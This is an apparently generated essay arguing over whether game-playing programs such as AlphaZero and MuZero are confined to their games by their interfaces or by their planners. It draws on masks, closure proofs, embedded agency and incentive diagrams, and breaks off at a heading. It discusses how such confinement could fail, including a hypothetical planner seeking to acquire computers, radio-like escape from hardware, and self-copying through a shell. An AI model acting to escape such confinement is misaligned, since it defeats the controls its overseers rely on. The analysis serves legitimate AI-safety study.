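# Fixed moves and closed inputs as the confinement of game-playing AI

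## How a game-playing program is connected to its game

A modern chess program plays far better than any person but does nothing except play chess. Explaining what confines it to chess requires first describing its inputs, its outputs, and the software that connects it to the board. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is a convenient example because its designers published the exact format of its inputs and outputs.

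### The loop of state, action and reward

AlphaZero uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook, sets out the field's standard model of how a program interacts with its task. The agent learns and makes the decisions, and the environment is everything else. At each step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state.

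Chess fits this picture with little forcing. The state is the position and the action is a move. The action set is the list of outputs a system can produce at one step, and Sutton and Barto allow it to differ from state to state, as it does in chess, where the legal moves change with every position. The transition function is the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. In the general case it deals in probabilities: Sutton and Barto write p(s′, r | s, a) for the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. Backgammon needs those probabilities, since dice intervene. Chess and Go do not. A move in either game leads to exactly one next position, as Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs, points out, so the transition function is simply the rulebook in a form that a computer can run. (From one player's seat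 the opponent's reply also belongs to the environment, and nobody can predict it with certainty. Game programs get round this by treating the two sides' moves one at a time.)

The reward in chess is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end. Sutton and Barto advise against anything more elaborate. If the program also earned points for taking pieces, it might learn to take them even when that loses the game.

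An observation is what the agent receives, which need not be the whole state. A poker player, for example, sees only some of the cards. A chess board shows nearly all of the state, but not whether the same position has already occurred twice or how many moves have passed without a capture or pawn move, and either can lead to a draw. Plaat notes in a footnote that such rules require a memory of earlier moves. A chess program's observation channel, meaning the inputs it receives while it runs, therefore has to carry more than the location of the pieces.

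Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's motors and the calculation of the reward. The boundary between agent and environment marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". A chess program has absolute control over which move it outputs, but the board, the opponent's reply and the score belong to its environment. Sutton and Barto add that the boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes, since it depends on which states, actions and rewards the designer has chosen. It describes a task and need not match the edge of any physical machine.

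The planner is the part of a system that compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks one. The interface is everything between the planner and the world: the actions the planner can output, whatever carries them out, and the inputs the planner receives.

### What goes into AlphaZero and what comes out

The core of AlphaZero is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of numbers that are adjusted during training. It takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible move and a number estimating how the game will end. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the full layout.

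The chess input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8×8 like the board. Six grids mark the squares that hold the current player's pieces, with one grid for pawns, one for knights and so on, and six more do the same for the opponent. Two others record how often the position has occurred. Each position therefore takes 14 grids, and the latest eight positions take 112. The other seven grids hold the colour of the player to move, the total number of moves, the castling rights of each side (two grids apiece) and the count of moves without progress. No grid records the clock, the opponent's name or anything else about the occasion.

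The network's output covers a fixed list of 4,672 encoded moves, which combine 64 starting squares with 73 types of move. Of the 73 types, 56 are straight-line moves of one to seven squares in any of eight directions. Eight are knight moves, and nine cover the rare cases in which a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes a knight, bishop or rook instead of a queen.

Most moves on this list are illegal in any given position. At the start of a game White has 20 legal moves, and the other 4,652 entries are illegal, such as moving a piece from an empty square. Some entries are never legal, such as moving seven squares from a corner off the edge of the board. AlphaZero uses a legal-move mask, a filter outside the neural network that sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. The program then renormalises, scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one again.

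*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example in which a network assigns the same raw score, 1.0, to each of four actions. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities (e is raised to the power of each score, and each result is divided by the total) gives each action a probability of 0.25. If the third action is illegal, the mask replaces its score with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the conversion. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0.00 and 0.33. Removing the third 0.25 and dividing the others by their sum, 0.75, gives the same result. The network's preference for the illegal action makes no difference. If the probabilities before masking had been 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the three legal actions would still have ended up at a third each.

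The mask also affects learning. In the same example, if the program takes the first action and earns a reward, the training step raises that action's score by 0.67 and lowers the other two legal scores by 0.33, while the illegal action's score does not change. The network therefore receives no correction about illegal moves. Huang and Ontañón prove this for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly from the rewards its own choices earned; AlphaZero learns differently. A mask covers only what its programmer wrote into it. Huang and Ontañón's experiments on a small strategy game masked the choice of units and targets but not the other details of an order, so the program could still issue invalid orders.

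Silver and colleagues used the same design for Go and for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess in which a player may put captured pieces back on the board. They trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | 8×8×119 | 9×9×362 | 19×19×17 |
| Encoded moves | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Self-play games in training | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
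| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |

The 362 moves in Go are the 361 points of the board plus the option to pass. The counts for chess and shogi mean less, because they depend on how the designers chose to write moves down. *Pgx*, a library of game simulators (Koyamada, Okano and colleagues, 2023), encodes the same game of shogi with 2,187 moves. Silver and colleagues also tried another encoding for chess and shogi and got almost identical results, with slightly slower training.

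### Search and training

AlphaZero plans its moves with a search rather than simply playing the move its network rates most probable. For each move during training, it follows 800 imaginary lines of play from the current position. At every step along a line, the search favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good positions so far. At the end of the line, the network estimates the outcome, and the search adds that estimate to the average for each move along the line. After 800 lines, the search counts how often it tried each available move. If it tried one move 600 times, another 150 times and a third 50 times, it returns the probabilities 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. In training, AlphaZero draws its move at random with these probabilities, and in a match it plays the move it tried most often.

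To follow an imaginary line the search has to compute the position that results from each move, and for this purpose Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules. The transition function thus runs in two places, once inside the planner, for positions that nobody has played, and once in the software that keeps the actual game. (MuZero, a later program, works with a learned model instead.)

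The training signal is remarkably thin. AlphaZero starts from random numbers and plays against itself. When a game ends, software applies the rules to the last position and scores it −1, 0 or +1. Games that run past a set length count as draws, except in Go, where the software stops the game and scores the board. The network's numbers then shift so as to reduce the following quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

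z is the score of the finished game and v is the score the network predicted, so the first term penalises wrong predictions. In the second term, π stands for the search's move probabilities and p for the network's, and the term shrinks as p gets closer to π. The third term discourages very large values among the network's parameters θ, and c sets its weight. Training uses no human games, and the formula refers only to positions, moves and results.

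AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games at one minute per move against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. DeepMind (2018) later reported a 1,000-game match at three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. No human played in either match. The claim that AlphaZero is superhuman at chess rests on these results, and that is reasonable enough, since chess programs had kept improving for two decades after Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997.

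### Who plays the move

The network and the search together produce an index, a number that picks out one entry in the list of encoded moves, and separate software makes the move. Koyamada and colleagues print a short example program for Go that shows this arrangement. A state object holds the game. The model receives three items from it: whose turn it is, the observation (19×19×17 numbers) and the legal-move mask (362 yes-or-no values). The model returns an action, and a function named "step" takes the old state and the action and produces the new state, along with any reward. This loop runs until the game is over. Their software, Pgx, is not DeepMind's, but its chess format is the same as AlphaZero's, and they trained a variant of AlphaZero on five of Pgx's smaller games.

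Two independent programs also need a way to exchange moves. Plaat mentions a server where Go programs play one another over the internet using a shared text format, the Go Text Protocol. Each program still outputs a move, and the protocol specifies how to write and send it.

### Language models as agents

The same loop describes newer systems built around a language model, a neural network that by itself only produces text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a system built on such a model that selects and executes actions through a harness. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it inputs and carries out its outputs. The simplest harness passes a prompt to the model, executes the action specified in the reply, adds the result to the next input and repeats.

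Gertler and colleagues complain that the word "harness" has no settled definition, though the recent ones are similar. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is all the code, configuration and execution logic other than the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness's jobs include deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call and how observations come back to it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. By this usage the Pgx loop is also a harness, though a very small one, with a Go network in place of the language model.

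Harnesses for programming commonly give the model a shell, a program that runs any command typed into it. They may also place the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep what runs inside it from reaching other systems. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the sandbox from the permission model, the rules about which actions the agent may take without asking a person. An agent can delete files it had no authority to delete while its sandbox remains intact, and an approval rule cannot stop a process that has already left the sandbox.

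## The argument that the interface does the confining

The same loop connects AlphaZero to a chess board and a language model to a shell, but AlphaZero can only move pieces, while the language model can delete files. One explanation attributes this difference entirely to the interface. On this view, AlphaZero is subject to confinement by the interface, meaning that its software gives it no way to affect anything outside the game, however well it plans and whatever its goal. The rival explanation is confinement by the planner, in which a system does not act outside a domain because its model or objective includes nothing beyond it. Both could be true of the same program, so watching AlphaZero play only chess does not show whether one or both confine it.

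### The premises and their authors

For a program that plays a board game, the argument goes like this:

1. Only outputs on the action list have any effect.
2. The game program turns each of these outputs into another game state and does nothing else.
3. The planner's inputs carry only game states.
4. Therefore no planner behind this interface, however capable, can bring about anything but game states.

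The numbered form is a reconstruction. People have mostly made the argument in passing, in disputes about chess and Go programs, and the plainest statement comes from a thread under an online post, *Chess bots do not have goals*. The post criticizes *The Problem*, an introduction to the dangers of AI for general readers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches those dangers. A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied that chess systems are safe because they have a very small action space, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". They argued that when a system has few possible outputs, someone can generate them all in advance and check whether any is dangerous. That would probably still work for lists several orders of magnitude longer than the list of chess moves, but it fails for general systems, whose possible outputs nobody could check by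 hand.

This argument is about checking moves, and it depends on premise 2. A person can go through all 4,672 encoded moves, but nobody can go through all the games those moves make up. (White's 20 first moves and Black's 20 replies already give 400 openings.) Checking the moves singly is enough only if harmless moves cannot add up to something harmful, which follows if every move produces a game state and nothing else. The MIRI employee assumes this, along with premise 1. Another commenter comes close to premise 3 by remarking that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, would learn almost nothing about its opponent from the opponent's moves.

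The post's author thinks the narrowness of the training environment matters, not the number of outputs. The author points out that a chess bot does not seek out more games in order to win more, or bait weaker opponents into mistakes, and attributes this to training, which never rewarded such behaviour. The second example is better evidence than the first. A program with AlphaZero's interface could not seek out more games even if its planner tried to, so either the interface or the training could explain why it doesn't. But baiting a weak opponent takes only legal moves, so if a chess program never does it, the reason must lie in the planner.

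Others have reasoned from the goal in the opposite direction. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, summarises a paper by Stephen Omohundro as arguing that if a computer's goal is to win at chess, anything in its way, including humans, is under threat. For AlphaZero the inference fails at premise 1, since threatening a human is not among the 4,672 entries. It is hard to find anyone who believes that actual chess programs pose such a threat. *Chess bots do not have goals* suggests that many people believe a chess bot would become dangerous with enough optimisation, but the MIRI employee replied that they had never heard anyone at the institute say so. The two disagree about why chess programs are safe, and the reason determines which other systems are safe too.

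### The proof and its limits

The argument has a formal core. Let S be the set of game states, A the action set and T the transition function, which maps S×A (all pairs of a state and an action) into S. A policy is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. Whatever the policy, a game that starts in S stays in S:

- The starting state s₀ is in S.
- If sₜ is in S and the policy picks aₜ from A, then sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ) is in S, because T returns nothing else.

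By induction, every later state is also in S. In chess, T is defined only for legal pairs of state and move, and the legal-move mask ensures that T never receives any others.

In tic-tac-toe, for example, each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so the board can have no more than 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, however skilled the players are.

The proof does not depend on how the policy works. It holds for a random policy and for a planner that has a perfect model of the world and wants to take it over. It does not use premise 3 either, so a policy that read the news before each move would still stay inside S. Premise 3 matters if premise 2 turns out to be false. A planner that receives only game states receives the same inputs on any two occasions with the same moves so far, however else they differ. It therefore makes the same choice on both, or chooses with the same probabilities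 if it picks at random. AlphaZero, for example, plays the same way against a child and a world champion as long as they have made the same moves. Because such a planner cannot tell the two occasions apart, it cannot adapt its off-board effects to either of them.

The proof is nearly trivial mathematically, because the definition of T already contains the conclusion. The only difficult question is whether a real machine behaves like T. A function only returns a value, whereas a computer evaluating it also draws power, gives off heat and takes time.

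A stronger statement is needed to support the claim that nothing outside the game changes. Write e for the state of everything else in the world. At each step two things happen:

- sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)
- eₜ₊₁ = G(eₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

G is the rule that updates the rest of the world. This notation assumes premise 1, since the planner enters the two lines only through its action aₜ. The words "nothing else" in premise 2 mean that G does not depend on s or a, so eₜ₊₁ = G(eₜ). If that is true, the induction works again, because e starts out the same under every policy and each later value depends only on the one before. No choice of moves can then affect e. This is the result people want when they say the interface confines the program, and it is only as reliable as the claim about G.

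The claim about G is false for chess as it takes place in the world, and it fails in at least three ways, through the machine, the players and the spectators. The software that carries out a move may have a fault, so that a legal move does something the rulebook does not provide for. The time a program spends on a move also reaches its opponent, although it is not on the list of moves; the long match between AlphaZero and Stockfish allowed three hours a game. A human opponent looks at the position and gets tired, resigns, or goes home and studies the opening. Among spectators, AlphaZero's moves can have effects that are not chess positions, such as DeepMind's published report of that match.

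The closure proof doesn't rule out these effects. None of them looks alarming, but the claim that they are harmless needs some other support.

### A stronger planner and a different interface

Two thought experiments separate what the interface contributes from what the planner contributes.

In the first, someone replaces AlphaZero's network and search with a far stronger planner that has a detailed model of human beings and the objective of acquiring as many computers as possible. The 4,672 entries, the mask and the game program stay the same. When the new planner picks a legal move, the position changes. It may play perfect chess or lose on purpose, but if premises 1 and 2 hold, it cannot acquire any computers. So the interface would be sufficient for confinement. This does not show that AlphaZero needs the interface, since its own planner might keep to chess without it.

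The second experiment keeps the planner and changes what carries out its outputs. Suppose each of the 4,672 entries triggered a particular bank transfer, while AlphaZero went on receiving positions from an ordinary game of chess. It would still choose whatever its search rated as the best move, and its choices would move real money, even though the planner has no goals involving banking. The choice among transfers would be arbitrary from a financial point of view, because AlphaZero's search predicts the results of its actions with the rules of chess, which contain no banks. An interface can therefore allow harm that no planner is pursuing.

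The argument that the confinement is "all in the interface" requires the planner to stay fixed, so "the same planner" has to mean more than the same search and training procedure. AlphaZero's procedure also worked for shogi and Go, and if someone gave it a simulator of bank accounts and a reward for the final balance, the resulting system would presumably steer money. But that system would have a new network and a new transition function inside its search, so it would be a different planner.

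### Logical chess and chess in the world

The proof is exactly true of chess as a mathematical object, which writers on AI risk call a "logical" game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, defines the term in *Logical game*, a wiki entry last updated in 2021, as a game that we treat, for a thought experiment, as having only its mathematical structure. He asks the reader to imagine that the universe consists only of the board and two players who stand outside it, and that the rules are unalterable laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the pieces while the opponent is looking elsewhere.

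Yudkowsky says that real-world chess is a rich domain and logical chess is not. A domain is rich relative to human intelligence if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and if people do not know enough about its workings to easily rule out particular events with certainty. Logical chess meets the first condition, since nobody can list the best strategies, but not the second. Even people who understand little of a strong program's play can be certain that no sequence of moves will drug the opponent, because the closure proof rules it out. I think this kind of certainty is the most the proof can provide, and for logical chess it is a lot.

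For an example of a domain that is narrow beyond dispute, though, Yudkowsky retreats to logical tic-tac-toe.

Even the pencil-and-paper game is played in a universe where everything acts on everything else. A pebble thrown on Earth, for example, pulls slightly on the Moon. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a companion page on the explanatory website Arbital, grants that the pebble is probably useless, because an AI presumably could not isolate any effect on the Moon that it could control.

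That concession is reasonable, but it changes the argument. Read strictly, premise 2 would confine any planner if it were true, but it is false of every physical machine. A more defensible version is that a program's outputs have no outside effects that its planner could predict and control. Whether that is true depends on the planner, since a more capable one might learn to control effects that a less capable one could not. The words "however capable" in the conclusion therefore need further justification.

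Arbital also lists ways to win a real game of chess off the board, most of which a program with AlphaZero's interface could not use. Most require a body or at least a voice, for example to offer the opponent candy, bribe the referees, switch pieces, or sabotage the cameras to make the opponent look like a cheat. Premise 1 rules these out because none is on the list of moves. A few need only moves. A program could choose a move that is especially likely to fool this opponent, given human psychology, or it could try to annoy the opponent or cause a lapse of memory. Such moves are legal, but they work by affecting the opponent's mind, which is not part of S. In the most exotic example, the machine uses no outputs and instead forces badly designed circuits to act as a radio, gets onto a nearby wireless network and builds a smarter agent there. If that were possible, it would refute premise 1,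 because the effect would come from the computation itself.

The page is marked as a work in progress and gives no evidence that any program has done these things or could. It is useful here as a list of places to look. Almost every real-world domain counts as rich under the page's definition, and its benchmark for a system with simpler options is an oracle that reports only whether mathematical statements are provable.

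### Alexei and Emmy

Yudkowsky assumes that his two players are outside the board. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from MIRI, examines how that assumption affects theories of rational action. Its example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it.

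Emmy has no such function. Her environment contains her, and her choice of action is one more fact about it. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can alter her and she can alter herself. Demski and Garrabrant first told the story in their blog post *Embedded Agents*, which introduces her with the sentence "Emmy is playing real life." They call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded", and the first feature of embedded agents they list is the lack of well-defined input and output channels.

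AlphaZero's planner models its task as Alexei does. Its search includes positions and moves but not the computer it runs on. That computer is in Emmy's situation, since it sits in a building, uses electricity and can break. The interface argument is sound to the extent that engineers can make the computer's physical situation irrelevant.

Alexei is also less confined than he looks. He can put down the controller and unplug the console. The screen and controller limit what he can do to the game, but nothing in the story limits what he can do to the rest of the world. For a chess program, premise 1 also has to state that the program has no way to act except through its interface.

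The formal version of Alexei is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every program that would have printed its observations and rewards so far, given its actions so far. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it is a very good stand-in for the unboundedly strong planner of the first thought experiment, and it shows a distinction that is missing from the story of Alexei. AIXI has a fixed list of actions and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with its environment, but that environment can be any computable world. If its actions were commands to a robot, the fixed channels would not stop AIXI from affecting whatever the robot could reach. AIXI therefore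 satisfies premise 1 but need not satisfy premise 2, which is the premise that provides the confinement.

It is less clear what a planner would do if it modelled itself as part of its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as believing that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, and compare it to a person playing a video game. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls this agent "decoupled", because it assumes that its choice of policy is independent of the environment. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant that predicts its own actions, observations and rewards with a single model. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, this variant can fail to learn even an environment that sends no observations and returns each action, a 0 or a 1, as the reward. They leave open whether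 the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence. A normalised version of the model does learn deterministic environments. These results concern prediction in idealised agents and give no reason to expect a chess program to discover the computer it runs on. They do show that the well-understood theory of very capable planners is mostly about agents like Alexei, and so mostly assumes the separation that premises 1 to 3 are supposed to establish.

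### Which test bears on which premise

Real systems provide evidence about each step of the argument, but most of it tests premise 2, which the argument depends on most.

| Test | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| What a planner's model and objective would rule out without the interface's help | The claim that the interface, and not the planner, does the confining |
| Short action lists whose entries have large effects | Premise 2 |
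| Legal moves that trigger faults in the game's software | Premise 2 |
| Knowledge that a model has before any input arrives | Premise 3, and how much closed inputs achieve |
| People who read a narrow output and act on it | Premise 2 |
| Agents with a shell, a browser or free text | Premises 2 and 3; premise 1 may hold but excludes little, since a shell accepts any command |
| A narrow interface built around a general agent | Whether engineers can make all three premises true again, and at what cost |

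## What the planner's own model and objective contribute

The rival explanation is that AlphaZero's planner confines it. Its search runs on the rules of chess, its network takes in grids of pieces, and its training signal is the result of a finished game. None of these includes files, money or people. If that is what confines AlphaZero to the game, the list of 4,672 moves matters very little, and a much longer list would be just as safe.

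Suppose an engineer connects AlphaZero to a shell by assigning a command to each of the 4,672 entries and packing the screen's text into the 119 input grids. The network's probabilities would still come from training on chess positions, and the search would still compute what each entry does to a chess board, as in the bank-transfer example. The commands sent to the shell would therefore be effectively random.

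Random commands could do damage, for example by deleting a directory, but they aren't chosen to work together towards a goal. If copying the program to another machine took ten particular commands in order, and each were chosen at random from the 4,672, about one attempt in 5 × 10³⁶ would succeed. The rival explanation is therefore right about any harm that takes several well-chosen steps, which AlphaZero would almost certainly not cause even with a shell.

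### "Cannot" and "has no reason to"

This explanation contains two claims. The first, about the model, is that AlphaZero cannot plan anything off the board because its search contains no states in which a computer has been copied or a person bribed. The second, about the objective, is that AlphaZero has no reason to do such things because its score counts only the results of games.

A program rewarded for a growing bank balance, but whose search covered only the rules of chess, would have a reason to steal and no way to work out how. If a chess program's objective is to win, and its model also includes the opponent's bank account and the fact that people accept bribes, it has a reason to offer a bribe. The same objective is harmless when the model contains only legal ways to win. So the claim that a program "has no reason to" do something depends on the model as well as the objective. This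 matters for a general language model playing chess, because its training data includes text about bribes and command shells.

### MuZero's learned rules

AlphaZero's search contains only chess positions because DeepMind wrote the rules of chess into it. DeepMind's later program MuZero searches without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three uses of the rules inside AlphaZero's search: computing the next position, masking the illegal moves at every position, and stopping when a game is over. MuZero replaces all three with networks. The first network turns the observed position into a hidden state, a block of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities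 and an expected result. The search follows 800 lines per move, as AlphaZero's does, but it passes through hidden states instead of positions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

Training adjusts MuZero's three networks together so that their predictions, up to five moves ahead, match the search's move probabilities, the rewards and the final result. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the hidden states are free to represent whatever helps with those predictions, so they need not describe a board. AlphaZero's model contains only positions by construction. If the same is true of MuZero's model, that is because MuZero has been trained only on games, and nothing outside a game would help to predict how the game ends. The same algorithm also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, where its input was the screen. What the planner's model contains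 depends on the training data and can't be determined from the program's code.

MuZero masks illegal moves only at the root of the search, the current position, where the game program can supply the list of legal moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. The training loss includes the term −π·log p, where π is the search's move probabilities and p is the network's. Suppose the network gives an illegal move a probability of 0.4, leaving only 0.6 for the legal moves. Even if it divides that 0.6 in the same proportions as the search, the term is 0.51 higher than it would be with nothing on the illegal move, so training pushes the 0.4 down.

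This is good evidence for the rival explanation, since the planner mostly follows the rules even where no filter enforces them. But the training games contain only legal moves because the mask at the root blocked all the others, so the planner's tendency to play legal moves came from the interface. MuZero's results also don't show what it would play without the root mask, because every move it has played passed through one.

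MuZero's learned model can produce positions that break the rules of the game. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of MuZero on two board games and three Atari games and added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. The board-game programs with a decoder scored slightly higher than those without one. The team then decoded a search tree from Gomoku, a game in which the first player to line up five stones wins. Some positions in the tree resulted from placing a stone on an occupied point. Others came after the end of the game, including one where White completed five in a row when Black had already won. The decoder produced blurry boards for these impossible positions.

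The program played well anyway. Its estimate of the result stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game, so White's late five in a row did not change the estimate that Black had won. Positions past the end took up a larger share of the tree as the game drew to a close and as the search grew, yet larger searches still made the program stronger at both Go and Gomoku. (In two of the Atari games, Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of lines.)

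The closure proof covers the game program's transition function but not the learned one inside MuZero's search, which does produce states that the rules forbid. The planner's model of the rules is only approximate, but no illegal move reaches the board because the mask at the root is exact. The impossible positions, such as a stone on an occupied point, are not evidence that the search considers actions outside the game, such as shell commands. However, the decoder could not have revealed such actions, since it returns a Gomoku board whatever the hidden state contains.

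### Training with a mask and then removing it

Huang and Ontañón removed the filter from the moves an agent actually plays. Their agents learned μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game, with a mask on the choice of which unit to command and which to attack. The agents harvested resources in episodes of at most 200 steps, earning one point for each resource a worker picked up and another for each it brought back to base. After training, they tested the same agents without the mask. They also trained other agents with no mask, which lost a small amount of reward for each invalid order. The table gives the results for a penalty of 0.01.

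| Map | Return with the mask | Return after removing the mask | Invalid unit selections per episode after removal | Return of agents trained with a penalty instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 1.0 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 |

When the mask was removed, the agents on the larger maps spent most of their turns trying to command units that were not there. They had not learned the rule, because the mask had always applied it for them, but they did better than chance. On the 24×24 map, only two of the 576 squares usually hold a unit that the agent can command, so a random choice would be valid about once in 290 tries. The agents chose a valid unit about a quarter of the time, assuming the episodes ran to the 200-step limit.

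The penalised agents had the rule in their objective instead of their interface. With the 0.01 penalty, they almost never selected an invalid unit on any map, even without a filter. Their performance didn't suffer on the smallest map, but on the others they hardly harvested anything, and Huang and Ontañón found that they took far longer than the masked agents to get their first reward.

Neither group of agents left the game. μRTS discards invalid orders, so removing the mask only moved the check from before the agent's choice to after it, and the worst that could happen was a wasted turn. The agents were also networks with no search, so they did not compare the predicted results of different orders. The experiment is about what a network learns when something else enforces the rules. These agents issued invalid orders because training had never taught them to avoid such orders, so the result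 does not show that a masked planner is trying to escape the game.

### A trained planner in a changed maze

If someone replaced the chess rules in AlphaZero's search with a perfect simulator of a shell, the search would have a correct model, but the network would still be trained on chess. No one seems to have tried this, but in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) tested a much milder change. They trained AlphaZero-style agents to cross an 8×8 maze with two walls, each with a gap, and then moved the gaps. At test time, the search used the new maze, while the network's estimates came from training on the old one.

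When both gaps switched sides, the standard algorithm failed even with a fairly large search. The network still gave high values to squares near the old gap, so the search kept returning there. Walking into a wall carried no penalty, and only the discount lowered those values. The discount multiplies a future reward by 0.95 for each step of delay, so it takes about 14 wasted steps to halve an estimate.

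Tamassia and Böhmer then changed the search and left the network unchanged. The new version always followed the line with the best current estimate, kept its search tree from one move to the next, and cut off any line that returned to a square it had already visited. It solved every altered maze with a small search. Cutting off the loops mattered most, and without it performance fell to about zero.

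The standard version's failure supports the idea that AlphaZero would be helpless outside chess, but the agent became competent again without any new training, which is a warning against relying on that helplessness. A planner's incompetence may depend on its search settings, which an engineer could change for some unrelated reason. Wider training also reduces it. Tamassia and Böhmer cite an earlier study of AlphaZero on modified tic-tac-toe, in which training on varied boards helped the program adapt to new ones. However, two mazes differ far less than chess and a shell do, and the goal stayed in the same corner throughout. The maze results also don't settle what a planner has a reason to do, since they only concern what it can do.

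### A test for reasons

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give "has no reason to" a precise meaning. They draw a task as a causal influence diagram, in which each variable is a node and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. One node is the agent's decision D and at least one is its utility U, the quantity it maximises. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if changing X is one of the ways its decision earns utility. Formally, there is such an incentive if, for every optimal policy π* and some alternative decision d,

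E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

where the averages assume that the agent follows π*. X_d is the value that X would have taken if the decision had been d, and U(X_d) is the utility when X alone takes that value and everything else goes ahead as before.

Their example is a website that chooses posts to get clicks. A post can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best policy shows a political post and gets a click with probability 0.6. Suppose also that the probability would drop to 0.4 if the user saw the same post but had the opinions they would have had after an apolitical one. The two sides of the formula then differ, so the system has an incentive to influence the user's opinions.

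The test can be applied without the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, which an interface can ensure, the agent cannot affect X. If no path leads from X to the utility, which depends on the objective, the agent may affect X but gains nothing by it, and any change in X is a side effect.

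The website is an example of both. Controlling the user's opinions before the visit would be valuable because they influence clicks, but no post can change them. The opinions after the visit lie on a causal path from the posts to the clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing that path by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. The posts might still change people's opinions, but the system would get no reward for doing so.

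AlphaZero's self-play fits the test if the decision is the choice of a whole policy, which the framework allows.

| Variable | Do the moves affect it? | Does it affect the score? | Incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later positions in the game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The replies of the opponent, another copy of the program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The heat the computer gives off | Slightly, if at all | No | No |
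| What people learn from published games | Yes | No | No |
| A human opponent's tiredness | No human plays in training | No | No |

The last row would be different if DeepMind had trained AlphaZero against people. Its moves could then tire or confuse the opponent, and the opponent's mistakes would affect the result, completing the path from moves to opponent to result. AlphaZero's search uses the same network to predict both players' moves, so a trap that only a weaker player would fall into has no special value. This helps explain why chess bots don't bait weak opponents.

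Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and that someone has to know the causal structure already. In self-play, engineers know most of that structure because they wrote the software that computes the score. But if a fault in the game program let some sequence of moves change the score directly, the diagram above would be missing an arrow, which would invalidate the analysis. The definition also concerns optimal policies, and a trained network is not optimal.

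A system with a narrow output can still have a more complex causal diagram than self-play. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyses a question-answering system that might influence the world with its answer instead of just predicting what will happen. If people act on the answer, and the system's score depends on whether the answer comes true, a path runs from the answer through people's behaviour to the score. Self-play has no such path, because its score comes from the final position.

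### AlphaGo's effect on human players

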